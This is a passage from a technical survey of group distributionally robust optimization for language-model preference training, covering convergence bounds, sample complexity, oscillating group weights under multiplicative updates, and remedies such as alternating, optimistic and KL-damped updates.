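Here $B_\Theta$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\ell$ are the limits on the parameters, the gradients and the loss. The number of steps needed to bring the bound down to a given error is proportional to $N/\min_g N_g$, the size of the whole dataset divided by the size of the smallest group. For two equal groups this ratio is 2. If the smaller group has 1% of the data, the ratio is 100, so the same bound takes 50 times as many steps. An 80/20 split takes 2.5 times as many. The five-country survey data are only mildly uneven and need 1.6 times as many steps as five equal groups.

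The ratio comes from the sampling. GR-DPO draws a comparison from the 1% group about once in 100 steps and multiplies its effect by 100, so the average squared size of these contributions is $100^2/100=100$ times that of an unscaled comparison. The figure of 50 is partly due to a loose step in the proof, which replaces every group's $N/N_g$ with the largest one. Without that step, the bound's loss term would require about 25 times as many steps, but the gradient term would still require 50 times as many.

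The scale of the loss matters even more. In the survey experiment, GR-IPO starts from a loss of 2,500, so $B_\ell$ is at least that large. The loss term alone then requires about 260,000 single-comparison steps to guarantee an error below a tenth of the starting loss, and 26 million for a hundredth, while the training set had about 2,000 comparisons. Real runs can converge much faster than a worst-case bound, but developers can't use a bound this loose to decide how long to train.

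For sampling every group with equal probability, the derivation by Ramesh and colleagues ends with

$$\mathbb E[\text{error}]\;\le\;2\sqrt{10K\cdot\frac{B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+K B_\ell^2\ln K}{T}}.$$

The proposition that introduces this derivation omits the first $K$, but the derivation must be the correct version. When all groups are equal in size, the two sampling schemes are the same, so their bounds should agree. Equal sizes also give $N/\min_g N_g=K$, so the bounds agree only if the first $K$ is included.

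Group sizes don't appear in this second bound, so by this bound a 1% group needs no more steps than an even split. That favours equal sampling for very uneven data, despite its lower numerical stability. With equal sampling, each comparison in the 1% group comes up 99 times as often as one in the other group. This repetition can cause overfitting, which the bound doesn't cover because it concerns loss on the training data.

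### How many samples group DRO needs

The method of Sagawa and colleagues, which samples one group per step, has an error bound with a factor of $K$ outside the square root, so it needs about $K^2\log K/\varepsilon^2$ samples to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. Zhang and colleagues attribute this large number to the sampled losses, which the method must multiply by $K$ to keep unbiased. They instead draw one example from every group at each step. Each step then uses $K$ samples, but the loss estimates vary so much less that the total number of samples falls by a factor of $K$.

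They achieve the same total with a single example per step by choosing the group with probability equal to its current weight. The model's update then needs no further weighting, because heavily weighted groups are already sampled more often. Updating the weights is harder, because each step measures the loss of only one group. The program has to scale up the losses of rarely sampled groups by dividing by their sampling probability, which can give enormous values when that probability is tiny. Zhang and colleagues add a small constant to the divisor, which reduces the swings but introduces a slight bias.

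| Method or limit | Error after $T$ steps | Samples for error $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| One example from a random group (Sagawa and colleagues) | $K\sqrt{\log K/T}$ | $K^2\log K/\varepsilon^2$ |
| One example from every group (Zhang and colleagues) | $\sqrt{\log K/T}$ | $K\log K/\varepsilon^2$ |
| One example from a group drawn by weight (Zhang and colleagues) | $\sqrt{K\log K/T}$ | $K\log K/\varepsilon^2$ |
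| Lower limit for any method, one example per step (Soma and colleagues) | $\sqrt{K/T}$ | $K/\varepsilon^2$ |

The table leaves out constants. Soma and colleagues prove the lower limit using a model with one parameter, $\theta$, between 0 and 1. The last group's loss is $\delta\theta$ plus a coin flip, and every other group's loss is $\delta(1-\theta)$ plus a flip of its own coin. If all the coins are fair, the best choice is $\theta=0.5$. If one other group's coin lands on 1 with probability $0.5+\delta$, the best choice is $\theta=1$. Every value of $\theta$ is at least $\delta/4$ from optimal in one of the two cases, so a method that always does better must distinguish them. Detecting a bias of $\delta$ takes about $1/\delta^2$ flips, and the biased coin could belong to any group but the last, so the total is about $K/\delta^2$.

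Experiments on convex problems fit this theory well. Soma and colleagues trained linear models to predict income from the census records of 48,842 people, in six groups defined by race and gender. The error of the average iterate fell at roughly $1/\sqrt T$ for the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues and for the two algorithms that Soma and colleagues developed. Those two converged faster, and in tests on synthetic data with 10, 50 and 100 groups, their advantage grew with the number of groups.

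*Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) considers easier problems, in which only a few groups can be the worst near the optimum. The algorithm still has to sample every group to identify those few, but the number of further samples it needs for high accuracy depends on how many there are rather than on the total number of groups, $K$.

These results assume that the program can keep drawing new examples from whichever group it chooses, but preference datasets are usually fixed before training. *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (2023) notes that a dataset collected in advance needs on the order of $dK/\varepsilon^2$ examples, where $d$ measures the complexity of the class of models. Choosing which group to sample as training proceeds can reduce that number, but only a developer who is still collecting preferences can do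 this.

For data with unequal group sizes, Zhang and colleagues change the objective by multiplying each group's loss by a fixed factor, and draw larger batches from larger groups. The error for group $g$ then falls roughly as $1/N_{\min}+1/\sqrt{N_g}$, where $N_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. If the smallest group has 100 examples, another group benefits from more data of its own until it has about 10,000 examples.

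A fixed dataset also allows faster optimization of the training loss. *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses variance reduction, which periodically computes an exact gradient over all the data and uses it to correct the noisy gradients in between. For smooth convex problems, the computation needed to reach error $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, but it also grows with the square root of the average group size $\bar n$. Ignoring constants, the method saves computation only when $\varepsilon$ is below $\sqrt{\ln K/\bar n}$, where $K$ is the number of groups. For five groups of 400 comparisons, this threshold is about 0.06.

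Even an exact solution for the training data can be an unreliable estimate of the best robust model for the population. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a related problem in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, where the developer has labelled data from several sources but only unlabelled data from the target. They prove that the estimate approaches the true solution quickly as the data grow. But its errors need not follow a normal distribution, so standard confidence intervals can fail. This happens when the groups are so similar that the data barely determine the weights, or when one group gets nearly all the weight.

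### Where training departs from the premises

The proof for GR-DPO covers the average of the parameters over the whole run, but the algorithm returns the last parameters. A low average regret doesn't rule out a poor last iterate, because the model may keep moving around the optimum without settling on it. A developer could keep a running average and release that instead, which requires storing one more copy of the trained parameters. For convex losses, the guarantee would then cover the model that people use. A similar mismatch has occurred in decentralized training, in which separate machines each hold their own version of the model. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization over Decentralized Networks*, observe that earlier guarantees applied to an average over all machines, which no machine had, and prove bounds for the local models instead.

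The updates also happen in a different order. In the proof, the model and the weights change at the same time, each using the other's previous value. GR-DPO changes the weights first and then scales the model's step by the new weight, so a comparison with a high loss increases its own influence. This hardly matters if the step size is tiny, but in the earlier example with a step size of 0.5, one comparison raised the minority's weight from 0.5 to 0.98, which makes the model's step almost twice as large as the proof assumes. The language-model experiments also used AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step, instead of the plain gradient step in the proof. Ramesh and colleagues cut its learning rate by a factor of ten whenever the worst-group validation loss had not improved for 4,000 iterations, and credit these adjustments with making training stable.

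Convexity is the most restrictive premise. Ramesh and colleagues show that the DPO loss is convex for a model that scores each answer with a linear function of fixed features, and they apply this to training only the final layer of a language model. This holds for their survey data, where each answer is a single letter, because the probabilities of two letters share a normalizing term that cancels when the loss compares them. In longer answers, every token has a normalizing term that depends on the preceding text. These terms generally don't cancel, so the loss can fail to be convex even if only the final layer is trained.

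Training several layers makes the problem worse, because the layers' parameters multiply one another. Suppose a network has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and its margin in favour of the preferred answer is $ab$. The settings $a=b=2$ and $a=b=-2$ both give a margin of 4 and a loss of 0.02. Their average is $a=b=0$, which gives a margin of zero and a loss of 0.69, the same as guessing. For convex losses, the opening inequality of the regret argument rules out an average that has a higher loss than both models.

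### A robust model that no fixed weights can produce

Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the robust model is a minimizer of the weighted loss for some fixed set of group weights. A developer who knew those weights could in principle train without adaptive reweighting, but finding them requires solving the min-max problem first.

Without convexity, suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues show this with two data points and a model with one parameter between 0 and 1. The following losses reproduce the numbers in their counterexample, with each data point as a group:

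$$L_1(\theta)=\theta+0.4\,\theta(1-\theta),\qquad L_2(\theta)=(1-\theta)+0.4\,\theta(1-\theta).$$

| $\theta$ | Loss of group 1 | Loss of group 2 | Worst-group loss | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The robust model is at $\theta=0.5$, with a worst-group loss of 0.6. For any fixed weights, the weighted loss is $w_1\theta+w_2(1-\theta)+0.4\,\theta(1-\theta)$. This curve is concave, so its lowest point is always at one end, where one group has a loss of 1.0. Convex losses with the same values at the ends could not have a robust optimum of 0.6, because the model midway between the ends would have a loss of at most 0.5 for each group.

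With equal weights, the slope at $\theta=0.5$ is zero, so gradient descent would stay there if it started exactly at that point. From anywhere else it moves away, because the equal-weight loss is highest there. Sagawa and colleagues make the general point that a robust model can be a stationary point of a weighted loss, where the gradient is zero, without minimizing that loss.

In this example, whether adaptive weights can find the robust model depends on the update rule. Under multiplicative weights, any small departure from $\theta=0.5$ and equal weights grows, whatever the step sizes. The softmax rule amounts to gradient descent on the log-sum-exp of the losses. At a temperature of 0.1, that objective has its minimum at $\theta=0.5$, so gradient descent with a small step can reach it. The weights there are equal, but unlike fixed equal weights, they change as soon as one group falls behind.

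### Guarantees without convexity

Most results for non-convex min-max problems guarantee only a stationary point, according to Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*. Such a point may be far from the best model. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) studies this wider class of problems and includes group DRO among its applications. It assumes an extended form of the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property. In its basic form, this property means that an objective can't become too flat near a stationary point while its value still differs from the value there. The property is hard to check for a large neural network.

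Cao and colleagues prove a stronger result for a much smaller model, a single neuron. The neuron applies a fixed function to a weighted sum of its inputs, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The labels in each group may contain arbitrary errors, but the inputs have to be well spread in every direction and rarely extreme. Before updating the neuron, their algorithm also extrapolates the group weights in the direction those weights last changed.

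The guarantee covers the final parameters, without averaging. They end up close to those of the best robust neuron, which bounds the learned neuron's loss. Under the group weights that are worst for the best robust neuron, the learned neuron's loss is at most a constant multiple of the best robust neuron's worst-group loss, plus a small error. The total sample count grows roughly as $Kd/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Cao and colleagues didn't try to make the constant small, and earlier hardness results rule out a constant of 1 for any efficient algorithm, even with one group.

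A constant-factor guarantee is useful when the best model has almost no loss, but preference data are rarely clean enough for that. If the best possible worst-group loss were 0.5 under the DPO loss, a guarantee of twice that would allow a loss of 1.0, which is worse than the 0.69 from a model that gives every comparison even odds.

Cao and colleagues also tried their weight update on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, continuing its pretraining on a mixture of text sources. They call the results promising but preliminary. The comparison used average accuracy over 11 tasks, so it doesn't show whether the method helped the worst group.

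## Why the weights can cycle instead of settling

Group DRO can oscillate around its best compromise for as long as training lasts. Multiplicative weights adds up past losses, so the worst group's weight keeps rising until that group catches up. Its weight is then at its peak, which pushes the model past the balance point until another group falls behind and the swing reverses. Whether these swings die out depends mainly on how sharply the losses curve near the balance point and on whether the model's update uses the old or new group weights.

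### Two groups and one parameter

The smallest useful example has a model with a single parameter $\theta$ and two groups that want different values of it:

$$L_1=(\theta-1)^2,\qquad L_2=(\theta+1)^2.$$

Worst-group loss is lowest at $\theta=0$, where both losses are 1. Write $u=\ln(w_1/w_2)$ for the log-odds of the group weights, $a$ for the model's step size and $b$ for the weight step size. Multiplicative weights adds $b(L_1-L_2)$ to $u$, and here the difference between the losses is exactly $-4\theta$. The gradient of the weighted loss is $2\theta-2(w_1-w_2)$, and when the weights are nearly equal, $w_1-w_2$ is close to $u/2$. Near the balance point, the two updates are therefore

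$$\theta\leftarrow(1-2a)\theta+au,\qquad u\leftarrow u-4b\theta.$$

Suppose the program updates $\theta$ and $u$ at the same time, each using the other's old value. Together, the updates form a 2×2 matrix with determinant $1-2a+4ab$. If $a$ is less than $4b$, then $\theta$ and $u$ oscillate, and each step multiplies the size of the swings by the square root of the determinant. The swings grow if $b$ is greater than $1/2$, because the determinant is then above 1. With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.6$, the determinant is 1.04 and the swings grow by about 2% a step. A full cycle takes about 13 steps, so the swings in each cycle are 29% larger than in the one before.

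A smaller model step slows this growth but can't stop it, because the limit of $1/2$ doesn't depend on $a$.

The growth eventually stops because $w_1-w_2$ can't exceed 1, however large $u$ becomes. With the same step sizes, the exact equations lead to a steady cycle of about 14 steps, in which each group's weight swings between 0.14 and 0.86. $\theta$ reaches 0.35 on either side of zero, where the worst-group loss is 1.82 instead of 1. Over a whole cycle $\theta$ averages zero, which is the right answer, so the guarantee for the average iterate still holds. But a developer who stops training when $\theta$ is near either extreme gets a much worse model.

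GR-DPO, which updates the weights first, makes what Ramesh and colleagues (2024) call an alternating update. In the example, using the new weights changes the model's update to

$$\theta\leftarrow(1-2a-4ab)\theta+au,$$

and the determinant falls to $1-2a$, which doesn't contain $b$ at all. The process is stable if $a$ is below 1 and $b$ is below $(1-a)/a$. For $a=0.1$ that limit is 9, compared with $1/2$ for simultaneous updates. With $b=0.6$, the swings now shrink by about 11% a step, and each is only a quarter as large as the last. Updating the model first and the weights second works equally well, because it is the same sequence of updates started half a step later.

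Simultaneous updating means training the model on weights that are one step out of date. Longer delays do more harm because they lower the limit on the weight step size $b$. If the weights are $m$ steps old and the model's steps are small, the limit is about $1/(2m)$, so weights that are ten steps old require $b$ to be below about 0.05.

The same calculation works for other losses. If the two losses have slopes of $-s$ and $s$ at the balance point and the same curvature $c$ (the second derivative), simultaneous updates settle when $b<c/s^2$. This limit falls with more conflict between the groups and rises with curvature. For two groups that always choose opposite answers, as in the eighty-against-twenty example, the DPO loss has slopes of 0.5 and a curvature of 0.25 in the log-odds of "A beats B", so the limit is 1. The IPO loss with a target margin of 50 has slopes of 100 and a curvature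 of 2, so its limit is 0.0002. Ramesh and colleagues (2024) used a step size 400 times smaller than this IPO limit for GR-IPO on the survey data.

### Losses without curvature

Now replace the losses with $-\theta$ and $\theta$. Worst-group loss is still lowest at zero, but both losses are straight lines, and nothing pulls $\theta$ back except the weights. The updates become

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\tfrac{a}{2}u,\qquad u\leftarrow u-2b\theta.$$

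If the program updates the model and the weights simultaneously, the determinant is $1+ab$. This is above 1 for any step sizes, so the swings always grow, by 3% a step with the values used before. If the program alternates the updates, the determinant is exactly 1, and for $ab<4$ the model and the weights circle the balance point without spiraling in or out, so only curvature can make the swings die out.

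Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give the general form of the simultaneous case. They study safe RLHF, which trains a language model to be as helpful as possible while meeting minimum safety scores. Each safety requirement has a multiplier that rises while the model violates it, and these multipliers correspond to group weights. For an objective that is linear in both the model and the multipliers, the update matrix has eigenvalues $1\pm i\alpha\sigma$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\sigma$ measures how strongly the two sides affect each other. Their magnitude, $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2\sigma^2}$, always exceeds 1.

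Li and colleagues also discuss avoiding the rotation by training the model almost to completion before each change in the multipliers. In the curved example, the best $\theta$ for given weights is about $u/2$, so the weight update becomes $u\leftarrow(1-2b)u$, and $u$ settles for any $b$ below 1. The simplified GR-IPO for small linear models does this, but a large language model would need a long training run for each weight update. With straight-line losses, solving for $\theta$ exactly makes the problem worse, because the best $\theta$ for any unequal weights lies at one end of its permitted range.

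### Multiplicative weights in zero-sum games

The straight-line example is a simple zero-sum game, in which one side gains whatever the other loses. Game theorists have studied the general case, where each player divides its choices among a set of options and adjusts the proportions by multiplicative weights. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only its own. In group DRO, a Nash equilibrium pairs a model that minimizes the weighted loss with weights that maximize it. The equilibrium is interior if every option has a positive share.

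Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that when both players use multiplicative weights, they move away from an interior equilibrium and toward the boundary, where some options have almost no probability. The KL divergence from the equilibrium to their current strategies never decreases. If the equilibrium gives some options no probability, the players drop those options and then move away from the equilibrium among the rest. Their average strategies over time still converge. The players also move away from equilibrium when they use different or decreasing step sizes, when they use gradient descent, or when more than two of them play on a network.

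This result is stronger than the one for the curved example, where a small enough weight step stopped the cycling completely. Without curvature, smaller steps only slow the process down.

*Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021) shows that random sampling drives players away from the equilibrium instead of breaking up the cycle. Each player picks one option at random according to its current shares, and both update on the result with fixed step sizes. Players that start exactly at the equilibrium would stay there without the randomness, but with it they leave, and the expected time to return to any region away from the boundary is infinite. In two-player games, the players spend nearly all their time in states where each gives almost everything to a single option. The paper calls this a "maximal disagreement" with the equilibrium,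 which mixes the options.

These theorems apply only in part to group DRO, because the weighted loss is always linear in the weights but rarely linear in the model. The closest match is training on reward without a KL penalty, as in MaxMin-RLHF with its penalty removed, because expected reward is linear in the answer probabilities. The DPO and IPO losses, by contrast, have some curvature.

### Extrapolating the next loss

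The most widely studied remedy is the optimistic update. Each side acts on a forecast of what it will face next, which it gets by assuming that the latest change will repeat. In place of the current loss $L^{(t)}$, the weights respond to $2L^{(t)}-L^{(t-1)}$. Starting from equal weights and chaining the updates together gives

$$w_g\propto\exp\Big(\eta\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{t}L_g^{(i)}+L_g^{(t)}\Big]\Big),$$

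so optimistic multiplicative weights is the ordinary method with the latest loss counted twice. This gives the integral rule the kind of proportional term that the work on Lagrange multipliers adds to prevent overshoot.

The table shows how much the swings change in size at each step near the balance point in the two examples, with $a=0.1$ and $b=0.6$.

| Update | Curved losses | Straight-line losses |
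|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | +2% | +3% |
| Alternating | −11% | 0% |
| Optimistic, for both the model and the weights | −28% | −3% |
| Alternating, with optimistic weights only | −25% | −3% |
| Mirror-prox | −22% | −3% |

Making only the group weight updates optimistic works almost as well as making both the weight and model updates optimistic, provided that the updates alternate. It also takes less memory, because an optimistic model update has to store the previous gradient, which is as large as the set of trained parameters, while an optimistic weight update stores one extra number per group.

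Mirror-prox, in the last row, computes a trial step for both sides, measures the losses and gradients there, and uses them to take the real step from the original position. This requires two gradient computations per step. Guo and colleagues use it for their related group DRO problem, where the optimization error shrinks as $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$.

### Slow convergence and long memory

In zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium, the last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights converges to that equilibrium, but it may take an extremely long time. In *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024) construct a game with two options per player and a small parameter $\delta$, in which the players are still a fixed distance from equilibrium after $1/\delta$ rounds. So no bound that depends only on the number of options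 and rounds can guarantee convergence.

Exchanging the players' roles turns their game into a problem about group weights, in which a developer mixes two models. Model 1 has a loss of $0.5-\delta$ on group 1 and 1 on group 2, while model 2 has a loss of 0.5 on group 1 and 0 on group 2. The best mixture is about half of each, which gives both groups a loss close to 0.5. At the equilibrium, group 2 has a weight of only about $\delta$.

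Training starts by shifting toward model 2, which is better on average. Group 1 is now the worst group by 0.5, and its accumulated loss climbs quickly until it has nearly all the weight. Under those weights, model 1 is better than model 2, but only by $\delta$, so the mixture drifts toward model 1 over roughly $1/\delta$ steps. Group 2 becomes the worst group when the mixture passes the halfway point, but by then group 1's lead in accumulated loss is so large that group 2's weight stays near zero, and the mixture continues toward model 1, which serves group 2 worst. Counting the latest loss twice barely changes a lead built up over hundreds of steps. In a simulation with $\delta=0.01$, Cai and colleagues (2024) found that the neglected option's share fell below $e^{-50}$, and they needed 1,000 digits of precision to track it.

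They attribute the slowness to memory and prove the same result for several other rules that act on accumulated losses. Optimistic gradient descent-ascent avoids this problem. Applied to group weights, it adds a multiple of the losses directly to the weights, then moves them to the nearest valid set of weights. Once a group's weight reaches zero, it can't fall further, so there is no deficit to make up when that group becomes the worst. The last iterate's distance from equilibrium falls as $1/\sqrt T$, with a constant that depends on the number of options and the size of the payoffs but not on where the equilibrium lies.

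Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, show that the number of steps to converge grows as $e^{1/\delta}$, leaving out constants, where $\delta$ is the smallest share that any option has at an interior equilibrium. They also prove that this can't be improved. Halving the smallest share from 0.1 to 0.05 thus multiplies the time by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The slowness comes from the softmax that converts accumulated losses into shares. When one share is close to 1, even a large change in accumulated loss hardly alters it, and the correction that makes the optimistic method converge almost vanishes. This is discouraging for training with many groups, since with twenty groups the smallest weight can't be more than 0.05.

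For games built from human preferences, *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) shows that the error of optimistic multiplicative weights shrinks by a constant factor per step. The convergence rate depends polynomially rather than exponentially on the constants of the game. The proof requires an equilibrium in which every option has a positive share, so it may not apply to group DRO, where a group that is easy to fit often has no weight at the optimum.

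### Larger look-ahead steps

Mirror-prox uses the same step size for the trial step and the real one. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (Fasoulakis, Pantazis and colleagues, 2021) makes the trial step very large and keeps the real step small. With a large enough trial step, each player's forecast is close to the opponent's best response to the current position, and the player then takes the real step against that forecast. In simulated games, the method converged about ten times faster than optimistic multiplicative weights in small games and hundreds of times faster in larger ones. Ordinary multiplicative weights failed to converge in the same comparison, and according to the paper a smaller step size would not have helped.

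The 2021 paper proved convergence for games with a unique equilibrium but gave no rate over time. Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, prove a geometric rate. Its factor depends on the game, as it does for the optimistic method, so convergence can still be slow in some games. In their experiments, the method matched or beat optimistic gradient descent-ascent, and the influence of old losses appears to fade quickly.

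Look-ahead updates can provably have high regret. This is a drawback for group DRO, because the regret bound for ordinary multiplicative weights holds however the model behaves, even when its losses aren't convex. Look-ahead updates lack that guarantee, but they converge faster in games where both players follow the prescribed updates.

The method is also hard to apply to a language model. A large trial step for the weights just puts nearly all the weight on the current worst group, but the equivalent step for the model would require training it fully under the current weights.

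### Turning the average into the last iterate

Since the average converges even when the last iterate doesn't, an algorithm could use the average as its current choice. But the players would then see payoffs for the averages, while the underlying learning rule needs payoffs for the individual choices. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) solves this for games with linear payoffs. If every player uses its running average, the payoff at step $t$ is the average of the $t$ payoffs that the individual choices would have earned. Multiplying it by $t$ and subtracting the $t-1$ earlier ones gives the payoff for the latest individual choice. Applied to optimistic multiplicative weights with $d$ options per player, this gives a last-iterate error proportional to $(\log d)/T$ after $T$ steps, with no constant that depends on where the equilibrium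 is.

The recovery step fails when the losses are curved. For the loss $(\theta-1)^2$, suppose the hidden choices at the first two steps are 0 and 2. Each has a loss of 1, but their average has a loss of 0, so the formula gives the second choice a loss of $2\times0-1=-1$ instead of 1. Cai and colleagues (2025) state that the reduction doesn't extend to general convex losses.

The method is also sensitive to noise, because it multiplies each new measurement by $t$. At step 1,000, an error of 0.01 in a measured loss becomes an error of 10. When the players see only the payoffs of the options they try, the paper handles this by repeating stage $t$ a number of times proportional to $t^4$, and the error then falls only as $T^{-1/5}$. A developer who needs one good model at the end of training has little reason to use the method, because saving a running average of the parameters is simpler.

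### KL penalties as damping

The KL penalty on the language model also supplies curvature. Suppose the reference model produces two answers equally often, and each of two groups gives a reward of 1 to a different answer and 0 to the other. As functions of the log-odds between the answers, the groups' expected rewards have slopes of $1/4$ and $-1/4$ and no curvature at the balance point. The penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ adds a curvature of $\beta/4$. With $s=1/4$ and $c=\beta/4$, the condition $b<c/s^2$ means that simultaneous updates settle if the weight step size $b$ is below $4\beta$. This limit is 0.4 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.04 at $\beta=0.01$, and with no penalty the swings always grow.

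The strongest results on this kind of damping come from Nash learning from human feedback, in which a language model competes against another model to produce the answer that people prefer. This framework doesn't assume that every answer has a single reward, so it can represent cyclic preferences. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ on both competitors, the game has a unique equilibrium. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that an update with step size $\eta$ multiplies the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current model by at most $1-\eta\beta$, provided that $\eta$ is no larger than $4\beta/(1+4\beta^2)$. At $\beta=0.1$, the largest permitted step halves the divergence within about 18 updates. At $\beta=0.01$, the bound rises to about 1,700 updates, because the guaranteed reduction at the largest step shrinks roughly with the square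 of $\beta$.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) shows that the speed of convergence depends on how far the preferences are from fitting a single reward. The paper measures this by $\|U\|_\oplus$, the largest error left after approximating the strength of preference between two answers as closely as possible with a separate term for each answer. It is zero if rewards fully explain the preferences. In each round, the algorithm computes the opponent's exact best reply to the current model, then updates the model with one KL penalty toward the reference and another toward the model's previous version. For a step size $\eta$ of up to $1/\|U\|_\oplus^2$, the KL divergence from the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least $1+\eta$ per round. If $\|U\|_\oplus$ is below 1, the algorithm converges even without the penalty toward the previous version.

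In their example, three annotators' rankings form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Two of the three prefer answer 2 to answer 1, two prefer 3 to 2, and two prefer 1 to 3. With a KL penalty of strength 1, $\|U\|_\oplus$ is $1/6$, and the total variation distance from the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 36 per round. Weakening the KL penalty to 0.1 raises $\|U\|_\oplus$ to 1.67. The theorem then applies only with the second penalty, and it guarantees only about a 26% reduction in KL divergence per round.

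That second penalty makes the algorithm hard to run, because the program has to sample from a blend of the current model and the reference model. Koriyama and Liang believe that geometric convergence for general preferences requires it.

In these games both competitors have a penalty, whereas in standard group DRO only the model can have one. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (Feoktistov, Ignashin et al., 2025) adds a KL penalty on the group weights, with strength $\lambda$, that pulls them toward a fixed distribution such as equal weights. Each step then shrinks $u$ a little before adding the new loss difference, so older differences gradually have less effect on the weights. In the straight-line example with simultaneous updates, the determinant becomes $1-b\lambda+ab$, so the swings die out if $\lambda$ is greater than the model's step size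 $a$.

Developers usually want the model to stay near its reference, so the penalty on the model is already part of the objective, but the penalty on the weights changes the objective from worst-group loss to the log-sum-exp. Cai and colleagues (2025) note that a developer could limit this kind of change by choosing a weak penalty suited to the planned length of training, but then only the final iterate would have a guarantee. Weakening the penalty gradually gives a guarantee at every step, but the known rate is only about $T^{-1/4}$.

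### Neural networks and noisy gradients

Two of these papers prove results for training that resembles practice. Feoktistov and colleagues combine optimistic updates and the penalty on the weights with Adam, the usual optimizer for neural networks, and estimate the losses from small batches. They prove that the model and the weights converge geometrically when the losses are convex, the gradients are exact and a plain gradient step replaces Adam. For a neural network with noisy gradients, they prove convergence but not a geometric rate. The method did better than standard training and earlier robust methods in their tests on unbalanced data, tabular data and adversarial attacks, but none of these tests involved preference training.

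Li and colleagues apply optimistic updates to both the language model and the safety multipliers. If training could set the probability of every answer directly, the last iterate would converge to the exact solution. For a neural network, they prove that it converges to a neighbourhood of the solution. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the estimation error and on how well the network can represent the best model. Their multipliers can take any non-negative value, but group weights must sum to one, so the proof would need some adaptation to cover group DRO.

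Noise greatly weakens the known guarantees for the last iterate. For two-player zero-sum games with noisy gradients, the best rate that Cai and colleagues (2025) report from earlier work is about $T^{-1/7}$. At that rate, halving the error takes 128 times as many steps, compared with four times for an average that converges as $1/\sqrt T$. These rates are upper bounds on the error, so actual runs may converge faster.

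The calculations for one parameter are in some ways more useful because they need only slopes and curvatures near a balance point, which a smooth neural network also has. They suggest alternating the updates, keeping the weights up to date, and extrapolating the weights' losses, all of which take almost no extra computation. These changes are not enough if the loss curves downward at the balance point, as in the earlier non-convex counterexample.

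A developer can also choose among the models saved during training. In the steady cycle of the curved example, $\theta$ passes close to zero twice every 14 steps, so good models keep appearing even though the run never settles. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove something similar for optimistic multiplicative weights in games with two options per player. The last iterate can converge arbitrarily slowly, but the best one so far approaches equilibrium at a rate of about $1/\sqrt T$, however small the equilibrium shares are. To find the best model, the developer has to measure every group's loss on held-out data at each checkpoint. Checkpoints spaced a whole number of cycles apart would all fall at the same point in the cycle and could all miss the good models.

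## Collapse onto one group and overcorrection

Reweighting can leave some groups with too little training even when the weights don't cycle. The weights may collapse onto one group, or they may overcorrect by staying on a group that has already caught up. Rules that accumulate losses are prone to both problems, because a group that has built up a lead in accumulated loss over a long time loses that lead slowly.

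### Recognizing the faults in a plot

In a plot of the group weights over time, collapse appears as one line near 1 and the others near 0 for a long stretch, while oscillation appears as lines that keep crossing. Both can happen in one run, with the weight jumping from group to group and staying near 1 after each jump.

The sign of overcorrection is a group whose weight stays high after its loss has dropped below another group's. Detecting it requires plotting the losses alongside the weights, because a weight of 0.8 may be exactly right for the worst group.

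*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) plots this lag for a simulated robot that had to keep a safety cost under a limit. The multiplier on the cost rises whenever the cost is above the limit, so it peaks when the cost falls back to the limit, a quarter of a cycle after the cost peaks. It then stays high for a while after the cost drops below the limit. Multiplicative weights has the same lag with two groups.

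Narrow or moving weights aren't always a fault. Panaganti and colleagues compared Prompt-GDRO with a class-based form of group DRO on MATH, a set of competition problems. The class-based version concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while Prompt-GDRO spread it over about 24. Accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with ordinary GRPO, 37.7% with the class-based version and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO, so even the narrower weights were better than no reweighting. In their main runs, the extra weight moved across the difficulty levels as the model improved, which they call a "traveling wave". Unlike oscillation, this movement is mostly in one direction.

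### How memory causes overcorrection

Suppose group X has accumulated 2 more units of loss than group Y, and the step size is 1. X has weight 0.88 and Y has weight 0.12. If Y's loss then exceeds X's by 0.1 at each step, the weights take 20 steps to become equal.

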